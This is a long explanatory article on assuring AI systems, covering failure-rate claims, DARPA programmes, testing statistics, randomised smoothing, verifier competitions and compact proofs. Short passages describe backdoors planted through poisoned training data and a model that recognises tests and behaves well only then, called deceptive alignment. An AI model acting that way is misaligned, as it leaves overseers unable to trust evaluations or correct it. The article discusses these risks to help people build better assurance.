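# Assured AI: understanding how AI systems reach decisions, and why that matters for safety and security

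## What "assured AI" means

An AI system is assured if evidence and argument can justify the claim that it will fail in a specified way at no more than a specified rate. "Assured AI" also refers to research on how to justify such claims. Most of this research comes from defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, where one wrong output can have serious consequences, and much of it is about how AI systems reach their decisions.

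People wanted assured AI before today's AI existed. In 2009 Jason Matheny joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and began asking analysts there whether they would use a computer model that forecast weapons tests, disease outbreaks and political instability. Matheny recalled in Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI* that they would, provided they could explain the model to a decision maker such as the secretary of defense.

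Suppose such a model estimates a 90% chance of a North Korean weapons test this week. The analyst who briefs the secretary can report that number, and perhaps how often the model was right in the past, but the secretary will also ask why the estimate is so high. It may be based on fresh vehicle tracks at a test site. It may be based only on the calendar, because past tests happened to cluster in certain months, or on a report that somebody planted to raise the model's estimate. The analyst sees the same 90% in each case, even though these cases call for very different decisions.

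Assurance means justifying a claim about how a system will behave. A usable claim specifies the behaviour to avoid, the maximum rate at which it may happen, and the conditions under which the system is meant to work, which engineers call its operational design domain. "Given these satellite and shipping data, the model will issue at most one false warning in 200 forecasts" is a usable claim because evidence could count against it, whereas "the model is reliable" is too vague to test.

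Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) defines assurance as a compelling case that a system deserves trust, not a guarantee. Its guide *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, last updated in December 2021, says that building the case includes trying to make the system misbehave, and that a team that finds no evidence against its system probably has not looked hard enough. How strong the case must be depends partly on how many copies of the system run and for how long. At one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, ten survey drones flying 100 hours each will produce an average of 0.01 failures in total. At the same rate, a thousand vehicles driving 2,000 hours a year each will average 20 failures a year.

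### From fault to failure

Engineers who work on aircraft and railway signalling distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is behaviour, visible from outside the system, that differs from what the system should do. An error is a wrong state inside the system that can lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a design mistake, a worn part, a flaw in the data or a hostile act. A fault can cause no error for years until the right circumstances arise, and an error may cancel out or be caught by a safeguard before it reaches the output.

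In the forecasting model, the fault could be a training archive in which almost every weapons test took place in spring. The error would arise when the model processes a report dated April and its internal values shift towards "test" because of the date. The failure is the resulting false warning. The same fault has no effect in November, so someone who counts false warnings over a quiet autumn will find none. False warnings in spring are one failure mode of the model, meaning one distinct way it departs from the behaviour people expect.

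An assurance team can intervene anywhere along this chain by removing faults, catching errors, or stopping a failure from doing damage. In conventional safety engineering, the team relies heavily on removing faults because it can read a program's code and work out almost completely how a critical component will behave. Nobody can do this for a large neural network. One common response is to trust the network as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are separate, usually simpler components that check its outputs and can block or replace them. Another is to try to recover some of that understanding, which requires examining what the network contains.

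### How a neural network turns an input into an output

A neural network is a long calculation. The input, whether a photograph or a written report, first becomes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. These go to a layer of nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes on a simple function of the total:

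*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the incoming numbers, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is the constant. A common choice for *f* leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a node might have two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of −0.5. If the inputs are 0.9 and 0.2, the total is 1.1, which the node passes on. If the inputs are swapped, the total is −1.0, so the node passes on zero. The node roughly detects when the first input is large and the second is small.

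The next layer does the same kind of arithmetic on the previous layer's outputs, and so on through anywhere from three layers to hundreds. The last layer produces the answer, such as a probability for each possible label. Researchers call the numbers that the nodes compute along the way "activations". A language model works on fragments of text instead of pixels and produces a probability for every fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

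Training software, rather than a person, sets the weights, which start out random. The software runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the gap. If *L* is the size of the gap, each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* is a small step size and the derivative measures how much *L* changes when *w* does. The software repeats this over millions of examples. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared the result to a box with millions of knobs, though the largest networks of that time, around 2017, already had close to a trillion weights.

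The builders choose the layout, the data and the measure of error, and the training procedure determines the rest. The measure of error depends only on the program's outputs. Any rule that gives right answers on the training examples therefore scores as well as the rule the builders had in mind, and they can't tell from the score which one the program has learned. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI, 2024), in an account of its work with the National Security Agency (NSA), describes programs for identifying fish that did well on a photograph of a fisherman holding a trout. Researchers found that the programs were responding to the hands and the water. Hands and water are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. A program that relies on this shortcut will do well on photographs that include hands and water but fail on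 one of a fish on a market stall.

Reading the weights does not reveal the shortcut, because the rule is spread across huge numbers of them. Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that an honest explanation would trace every firing of every node, and that no human could interpret the result. A developer with the weights has complete information about the calculation and can reproduce it exactly, but lacks a description short enough for a person to follow and accurate enough to predict what the network will do on the next input. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually caused the output, not just a plausible cause. They call a method black-box if it uses only inputs and outputs, and white-box if it also uses activations and other internal values.

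### Accidents and adversaries

The planted report in the forecasting example poses a different problem from the calendar shortcut. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, draw the line by intent. A safe system, on their definition, avoids causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data and surroundings. A secure one withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operation. (Usage elsewhere is looser, and some policy documents file malicious use under safety.)

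Their example is sending a message over a noisy line. Because noise may garble the message, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text by a public method, and the receiver computes it again to see whether the two match. This detects accidental changes but not deliberate ones, because someone who intercepts and rewrites the message can also recompute the checksum. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

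A low failure rate gives less assurance about security than about safety. A classifier might mislabel one photograph in a million. If photographs arrive in the same mix as in the tests, its users may not see a mistake for years, but an attacker who finds a photograph it mislabels can present that photograph every time. A safety claim can therefore be about how often the system fails on the inputs it ordinarily receives, while a security claim has to cover the worst input an attacker could present, given stated limits on what the attacker knows and can change. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) describes this gap in language models, whose safety measures reduce accidental harm but fail against attackers who search for inputs that defeat them.

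Attackers can also tamper with a model before deployment by planting a backdoor. This is a fault designed to stay dormant through testing and appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Dstl warns that altering a small amount of the training data is enough to create one.

Safety and security affect each other. A hijacked car can crash just as a badly designed one can, and an accidental flaw in training, such as the reliance on hands and water, gives an attacker a way to fool the model. Lin and colleagues also note that the transparency that helps engineers debug a system may show attackers where it is weak.

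### Explanation, guarantee or documented process

Institutions that speak of assuring AI agree more on the aim than on what would meet it. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, considers revealing the reasoning behind a network's decisions a critical part of assuring safety, security and robustness. The failures it wants to prevent include both design flaws and the work of adversaries. Its reason for insisting on explanation is clearest in nuclear nonproliferation, where models have few examples to learn from because nuclear explosions and weapons programmes are rare. In PNNL's *Explainable AI* (2021), Mark Greaves, a scientist at the laboratory, contrasts this problem with online shopping, where a retailer has enormous amounts of data and recommending the wrong lawn mower does little harm, whereas a wrong probability that a country has a nuclear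 weapon is a far more serious mistake. Greaves wants the system at least to produce explanations, so that experts can check its conclusions and use their own knowledge to fill gaps in its training.

Elsewhere the laboratory uses the word more broadly. For the power grid and other infrastructure, PNNL (2024) says that AI assurance includes developing techniques to verify and validate that systems do what people expect. Someone can do this without an explanation of how a system reaches its decisions.

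GTRI, working with the NSA's Laboratory for Advanced Cybersecurity Research, uses the term for several lines of work. Its researchers want to show mathematically that a model's outputs will be as expected within a certain range of inputs. They also pursue three approaches to explanation. "Uncertainty classification" identifies the inputs on which a given model should do well, so that users can send the others to a different model. GTRI expects this to cut false positives sharply. "Deep learning introspection" follows data through the network to see what leads to a decision. "Counterfactual demonstrations" lay out the courses of action the system could have taken but did not, so that a person can compare them with the one it took. Only introspection involves examining the inside of the network, and uncertainty classification would be useful even if nobody learned why a model does badly on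 the inputs it diverts.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) calls many of its applications "high regret", meaning that a faulty decision can endanger people or cost a great deal. It wants "assured" machine learning to come with rigorous guarantees of robustness, fairness and privacy, drawn from optimisation, information theory and statistical learning theory. Its description does not include explanation. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020), by Shipp, Clouse and colleagues from the US Army, the NSA and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, uses "assured" chiefly for models that withstand adversaries who try to deceive or manipulate them.

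Dstl's version of assured AI relies on documents and argument. It distinguishes process-based assurance, which draws confidence from how a team built the system, from product-based assurance, which draws confidence from tests of the finished system. Dstl expects an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to a claim, to use both. It acknowledges that this method is harder to apply to AI. In ordinary engineering, a broad requirement breaks down into precise ones that a tester can check one at a time. In machine learning, the training data express part of the requirement ("pictures like this are cats"), and the pieces of evidence don't fit together as well.

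*A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) reviewed work from 1985 to 2021, found conflicting approaches, and gives the widest definition. It defines assurance as a process, applied throughout development, that makes a system's outcomes valid, verified, trustworthy, explainable to a layman, ethical, unbiased and fair. These aims are hard to object to, but it is also hard to tell when a team has met them. Unless a claim of assurance states a behaviour and a rate, no test result could show that it is false.

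In practice, a system can be assured in one of these senses but not the others. A proof that small changes to a photograph cannot alter its label holds even if nobody knows why the network chose that label, and the label may be wrong. A faithful explanation that the model relies on hands and water reveals a fault, but not how often it will cause a failure. A team can also keep thorough records of its work and still build a bad model.

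Understanding how an AI system works may not be necessary if trials can show that it is safe. Joel Dudley of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai led work on Deep Patient, a network trained on the records of 700,000 patients to forecast their diagnoses. Dudley was not much troubled that it was a black box, so long as its models could be proven safe in clinical trials, and pointed out that doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work. His argument is serious and probably right for a hospital with a steady supply of patients, but it is much weaker for Greaves, who cannot run a trial on several hundred nuclear programmes. The case for explanation is strongest where failures are too rare to count, where the conditions of use will differ from those of the test, or where an adversary picks the inputs, all of which are common in national security work.

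### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system in a given setting and does not depend on how anyone feels about it. Assurance concerns trustworthiness. Explanations can affect both, which makes them risky, because a fluent explanation of a bad forecast can raise an analyst's trust without improving the forecast.

Too little trust is also a problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites a 2021 warning from the US National Security Commission on AI. If AI systems seem unreliable or unpredictable, the commission wrote, they will "stall out", because leaders will not adopt them and operators will not rely on them. The sensible goal is for people to rely on a system more when it is likely to be right and less when it is not, which researchers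 call calibrated trust. Jessica Inman, a senior research scientist at GTRI, described the same goal for operators: "We don't want operators to just blindly trust the algorithm."

### Government programmes since 2016

The field got its first large budget from a programme whose stated purpose was calibrated trust. In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, invited proposals for "explainable AI". Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* listed questions that a user should be able to answer, including "when do you fail" and "when can I trust you". The programme ran from May 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and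 convey how they will behave in future. The last requirement is the most demanding, because the explanation must include a prediction that someone can check.

Eleven teams developed techniques, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA foresaw three strategies. "Deep explanation" alters neural networks so that they learn features a person can follow. "Interpretable models" replace them with more structured methods whose workings people can inspect. "Model induction" treats any model as a black box, experiments on it, and infers a simpler model that approximates its behaviour. The work responded to an apparent trade-off, in which the most accurate methods tended to be the hardest to explain. DARPA also held that only experiments with human users could establish whether an explanation works, and the teams ran such experiments.

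Shipp and colleagues list other programmes of the period that addressed related parts of the problem: DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception and Assured Autonomy, and IARPA's Trojans in AI. DARPA later added Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning. The research institute SRI says this programme looks for new ways to assure that autonomous systems will operate safely and perform as intended.

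Interpretability, the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs, became a matter of national policy on 23 July 2025, when the White House issued America's AI Action Plan. AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), states that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" and that the resulting unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The plan recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack, that the federal research strategy prioritise all three, and that academics test AI systems for transparency and security flaws in a hackathon.

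Two DARPA programmes followed in 2026. One is *CLARA*, for which the agency published a call on 10 February. It responds to the complaint that developers usually add a reasoning component to a language model as an afterthought, which gives only weak assurance. CLARA aims to integrate machine learning closely with automated reasoning, software that derives conclusions by explicit logical steps, so that results come with a proof. An amendment from DARPA (2026) moved the proposal deadline to 17 April and the expected start to 22 June.

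CLARA defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated proofs and vetted building blocks of logic. The proof serves as both explanation and guarantee, though a valid proof can have more steps than any analyst will read. One prospective bidder asked whether the proofs alone would establish that humans can follow them, or whether teams should plan for the ethics approval that studies on people require. DARPA replied in its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) that only teams doing independent verification might need to plan for it. Developers can therefore build their systems without testing the explanations on people, a marked change from the 2017 rule.

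AI Forge is the programme that the Action Plan had asked for. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models. Its agenda grew out of a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. University teams will do the research, in projects that DARPA expects to last up to a year and cost $750,000 to $3 million or more. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information, according to its *AI Forge* page.

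DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the research agenda issued in June, sets the goal of "operational interpretability", meaning methods that people can verify, that suit the user's role, and that are shown to work on benchmarks resembling real missions. The agenda lists fifteen research challenges, five each for interpretability, control and robustness against attack. Under interpretability, DARPA wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress, whereas most current methods establish only that some feature mattered. It also wants to find the root of failures that emerge after a long series of interactions, when investigators have no access to the model's internals. Two other challenges are to generate explanations automatically without producing "fluent but unfaithful narratives", and to trace the plans, tool use and memory of AI agents, systems that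 carry out tasks over many steps. Finally, DARPA wants ways to evaluate AI that does science beyond the reach of human experts.

The stated aim of this work is to let decision makers deploy AI with "justified confidence", which means the same as assurance. DARPA does not specify a failure rate for any of the five interpretability challenges. It plans to revise the agenda every six months.

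## What testing and proof can establish about a model

The plainest way to test a claim about a failure rate is to run the system many times under the stated conditions and check whether the number of failures fits the claim. Rare failures require more trials than most projects can run, and the count is weak evidence unless the trials resemble real use. A mathematical proof covers every input in a set without sampling, but someone has to specify the set and the property to prove.

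### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The chance that *n* trials in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean trials, a tester can rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a run unlikely. By convention "unlikely" means a chance of 5% or less, which gives 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

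The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. To support the claim that a forecasting model issues at most one false warning in 200 forecasts, a team needs about 600 forecasts without a false warning, which takes eleven and a half years at one forecast a week. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and one in a billion takes about 3 billion.

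These figures assume that no trial fails. With one failure, the tester needs about 4.7/*p* trials to support the same claim. If the developers retrain the network in response, they may change every weight, and the earlier trials will then have tested a different network.

Two papers from 1993 made this argument about the software in aircraft and nuclear plants: Ricky Butler and George Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied it to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that, a company would need to drive them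 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

Matching human drivers may not satisfy the public. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that even a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near enough. Bloomfield and Rushby think the target could be 100 or 1,000 times better than a human. The same fleet would need 1,250 years to show that it was 100 times better. A company can gather miles faster by carrying paying passengers, but those passengers and everyone else on the road bear the risk while it collects the evidence.

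Commercial aircraft must meet an even stricter standard, about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing and the tester knows nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running for another *n* without failing. (If every value of *p* was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of *n* more successes is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), close to a half.) Establishing even odds of a billion safe hours would therefore take a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years.

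Aircraft nevertheless get certified, and their safety record is excellent. This is possible because testers know more than the test results. Engineers examine the design and how the manufacturer built it until they are confident that it contains few or no faults. If they are 95% sure that a system has no faults, they are already 95% sure that it will never fail because of one, and testing only has to address the 5% chance that it does have faults. On this basis, Bloomfield and Rushby say, *n* hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more. Certifying the few aircraft that fly in the first year might require confidence in 100,000 hours of operation, which 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would provide. A first year without failures then supports a second year with a larger fleet. People who fly early accept a somewhat higher risk than those who fly later.

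In this calculation, understanding the design cuts the necessary testing by a factor of ten. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can yet claim to understand a neural network in this way, and would rely mainly on guards instead.

### When tests stop resembling use

The 3/*p* rule holds only if testers draw their trials from the same distribution as real use. Bloomfield and Rushby say that simply using the system "randomly" does not achieve this. The test rig has to reproduce the real environment, and testers need an accurate profile of how people will use the system. They also have to judge correctly whether each trial succeeded.

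A model's accuracy can fall if conditions change after testing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a network that recognises road signs. Its developers trained it on German photographs. It correctly labels 96% of German test images, but only 88% of Belgian photographs and 82% of Chinese photographs of the same types of sign. Testing on more German photographs would have made the 96% figure more precise, but would not have revealed the lower accuracy on Belgian and Chinese signs.

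Situations left out of testing can make a system's failure rate much higher than its test results indicate, even if those situations are rare. Suppose a car's tests show one failure in a million trips, but one trip in a thousand meets a situation the tests left out, and the car fails in a tenth of those. Its true failure rate is then about one in ten thousand, a hundred times worse than the tests indicated. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic signals. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) describes how a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights flashing. The remote staff who assist the cars were apparently overwhelmed, and Waymo halted its service for the day. The cars also failed together for the same reason, whereas the formula assumes that trials are independent.

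An adversary can choose inputs that make the system fail, which breaks the assumption that inputs in use will resemble those in the tests. *Trustworthy AI*, a review article in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of graffiti that makes a classifier stop recognising a stop sign. Backdoors are worse, because random testing can easily miss a trigger that the person who planted it can use every time. If the trigger turns up by chance in one input in a trillion, 3 million random tests have about three chances in a million of hitting it.

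Testers should search for bad inputs as an attacker would. But if they find none, it is hard to estimate a failure rate, because a better search might have found some. Researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere built SoundnessBench, a set of test problems with deliberately hidden failures that standard attack methods have trouble finding.

Test results can also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the pattern of an official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls, which it relaxed on the road. A language model could learn to do something similar without anyone programming it, because test prompts often contain clues such as placeholder names or suspiciously tidy scenarios. Researchers call the most worrying form "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves as its developers want during training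 and testing but has other aims. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, judge that standard safety methods based on behaviour, including searching for harmful outputs, are not robust to it. Running more tests that the model can recognise does not help, because the results are evidence only of how it behaves in tests. Testers need to make their tests indistinguishable from real use, or find evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

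### A guaranteed radius around one input

A proof holds for every input in the set it covers, no matter who chooses the input. One of the simplest methods to explain is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave a rigorous basis in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It turns an existing classifier into a more stable one. To label a photograph, the software makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs the original classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label.

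Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*A the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed label stays the same for every alteration of the photograph smaller than

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. 99% of the area under the curve lies below 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

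The formula comes from calculating the most damage an alteration could do. If someone shifts the photograph by a distance *d*, its noisy copies still overlap heavily with those of the original. In the worst case over all possible classifiers, the shift lowers Φ⁻¹(*p*A) by *d*/*σ* and raises Φ⁻¹(*p*B) by the same amount. The runner-up therefore cannot become as probable as the leading class until *d* reaches *R*. The argument does not depend on how the classifier works, so the method applies to a network of any size.

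The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, each of which runs from 0 to 1. A typical colour photograph for such a classifier has 150,528 values. An attacker who spreads a distance of 1.16 evenly over them can change each by about 0.003, less than one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The same distance is not enough to turn a single pixel from black to white, which takes 1.73.

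The software estimates *p*A by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty. The sampling assumption is safe here because the tester generates the noise, but the number of samples limits the claim. If all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that *p*A is at least 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 1.9 for *σ* = 0.5. More noise would allow a larger radius, but it would also obscure the picture and reduce accuracy.

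A radius like this covers only small changes. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees doesn't change its meaning, but it usually changes the pixel values by far more than 1.16. LLNL says its scientific data contain bias, noise, unknown transformations, adversarial corruption and other distribution shifts.

### What a neural-network verifier does

A verifier is a program that uses a network's weights to check whether the network meets a specification. The specification consists of a set of inputs, such as every image within a certain distance of a given photograph, and a condition that the outputs must meet, such as "the label is still 'stop sign'". The verifier is also given a time limit. It either reports that no input in the set breaks the condition, produces an input that does, or stops without an answer.

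The basic technique is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. The previous section described a node with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, which turns inputs of 0.9 and 0.2 into 1.1. If each input can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, the total ranges from 0.8 (when the inputs are 0.8 and 0.3) to 1.4 (when they are 1.0 and 0.1). This one calculation covers all of the infinitely many possible inputs within those limits. The verifier passes the resulting range to the next layer and continues to the output.

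The ranges grow too wide. If two nodes compute the same quantity and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the answer is always zero, but the ranges allow one node to be at its maximum while the other is at its minimum. Better verifiers track how the nodes vary together. When the result is still too loose, they divide the problem into cases, such as one where a node's total is positive and one where it is negative, and bound each case separately. Each split can double the number of cases, which makes large networks hard to verify.

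Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which had 25 sets of problems. The 2026 round had 30 sets and 13 verifiers. In both years the networks included VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. It was the largest in 2026, when most of the others had between a few thousand and a few million. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had fewer than 80,000 weights because their proposers had cut them down to two or three layers.

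Verifiers can't necessarily prove much about a network just because the competition includes it. Some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. Several other networks have more than 60 million weights but take only two or five numbers as input, so verifiers have far fewer possibilities to cover than they would with an image. VGGNet16 is also thousands of times smaller than networks with a trillion weights.

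Within these limits the tools do well. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Many of the problems come from networks that people want to use. One set has 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried to verify them, some of the problems took days and some never finished, whereas the competition now allows about two minutes for each. Another set, from Collins Aerospace, has networks that estimate how much working life an aircraft component has left. The tools have to determine whether the estimate stays in the expected range whenever the sensor readings fall within certain limits.

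Training a model to be easier to verify makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained this way. One of them sorts small photographs into ten classes and gets 83.5% right. For 66% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN can also prove that the classifier will still give the correct label if every pixel value changes by any amount up to 2 steps in 255. When the developers trained the same design to tolerate 8 steps, its accuracy fell to 57% and the proven share to 35%. Networks trained without this aim get well over 95% of these photographs right. A hospital or an army might reasonably prefer the more accurate network, unless it expects somebody to tamper with its images.

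These percentages also depend on the sample. The verifier proves something about the neighbourhood of each photograph in a test set of 10,000. A team can expect the same proven share among later photographs only if it assumes they will resemble the test set. It can avoid that assumption by running the verifier on each new photograph, but α,β-CROWN failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 5% of the problems across six such networks. Sampling is less of a problem for the aircraft networks because they take only five numbers as input, so a specification can cover large regions of the inputs they will encounter.

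Verifiers are also programs, and they have bugs. The organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, and one from the winner. They recorded none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code to write it. By the 3/*p* rule, Vibecheck's 3,108 answers without a known error support an error rate below about one in a thousand on similar problems. The true rate could be higher, because the organisers usually learn that a "proved" answer is wrong only when another tool finds a counterexample. They eventually want to require every verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it.

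### What a proof leaves out

*Trustworthy AI* observes that "verification of AI systems will be limited to what can be formalized". This restriction is mild for the collision-avoidance networks, because their inputs describe the two aircraft's positions and motion, and an engineer can write down which situations are dangerous. For a camera on a car, the property that matters is something like "the system brakes for pedestrians", and nobody knows how to define a pedestrian as a set of pixel values. Researchers instead prove that small changes to the pixels don't alter the label, a property they can state formally but that may have little to do with how the system will fail. For example, the fish classifier that relied on hands and water could pass every such check.

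One response is to use another network to define the set of inputs. In one group of problems in the competition, a network generates road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier has to show that a second network estimates the distance correctly for all of them. This is closer to what a driver cares about. But the proof covers only scenes the generator can produce, and somebody still has to check whether those scenes resemble real roads.

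A set of problems about text has a similar gap. The researchers who built it want to guarantee that a small classifier notices when people ask a chatbot whether it is human. They take such a question, produce variants with the same meaning, convert each variant into 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier then checks every point in the box. Some of those points correspond to no sentence, and a rephrasing that nobody thought of may lie outside the box. In another set, for networks that plan the flow of electricity through a grid, the developers acknowledge that the variations in demand they allow do not exactly match physical laws.

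*Trustworthy AI* expresses the general difficulty in the notation of formal verification, where *M* ⊨ *P* means that the system *M* has the property *P*. For machine learning, the article proposes writing *D*, *M* ⊨ *P*, where *D* describes the data, including data not yet seen. This makes the assumption about the data explicit, but it leaves open why anyone should trust *D*, which may contain the same assumptions that went into building the model. The article suggests checking *D* separately with statistical tools, or starting with a description simple enough for a person to inspect and refining it. Under either approach, the result still depends on whether *D* matches the real world, which has to be judged from evidence because it cannot be proved.

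Some researchers have proposed proving that an AI system is safe relative to a formal model of the world it acts in, an approach called "Guaranteed Safe AI". Bloomfield and Rushby call these proposals speculative, which seems fair for systems that deal with people on a street. A warehouse robot in a fenced area is a more promising candidate because its world consists of positions and speeds.

### Compact proofs

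The proofs so far rely little on any understanding of what a network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such understanding can shorten a proof of a model's accuracy over all inputs, rather than its stability around a single input.

In one study, researchers trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running a model on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is. The models' average accuracy is 99.92%. This brute-force proof requires no insight into how a model works, but it quickly becomes infeasible as the inputs get longer.

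The researchers then worked out how the models find the largest number. A transformer's attention step gives each item in the input a weight and blends the items accordingly. In these models, the weight depends almost entirely on the size of the number, and rises by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. The largest number therefore dominates the blend, and the rest of the circuit copies it to the output.

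This explanation allows shortcuts in the proof. Because attention blends its inputs, the researchers could show that a model that is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers each, is also right on mixtures of them. That reduces the number of cases to check from 64⁴ to roughly 64³. Further shortcuts replace parts of the model with a simplified version ("bigger numbers get more attention") and assume that whatever the simplification ignores causes the largest possible error.

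| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check only the simple inputs | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also simplify how the parts combine | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The second proof needs about one four-millionth of the computation of the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The later proofs save much less computation and weaken the guarantee far more. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for models that matched the simplified version more closely. This suggests grading an explanation by whether it helps prove a strong result with little computation, as a faithful explanation should.

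In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used this test to settle a disagreement about how small networks learn to combine permutations, which means working out the result of shuffling five objects one way and then another. Other researchers had published two different explanations, but Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either. Their own explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than checking every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The guarantee was weaker for the other 55%, although those networks had learned the same task.

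This method is attractive for assurance mainly because a wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee. The checking program takes in the model's weights and the proposed explanation, and is built so that the figure it returns never exceeds the model's true accuracy. A mistaken explanation, however plausible, only leads to a low figure. Few other ways of judging an explanation offer this protection.

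The obstacle to such proofs is size. When Gross and colleagues simplified one combined part of their model, the error was small. When they simplified that part's components separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The leftover errors look like noise and mostly cancel out in practice, but nobody has a short argument that they must.

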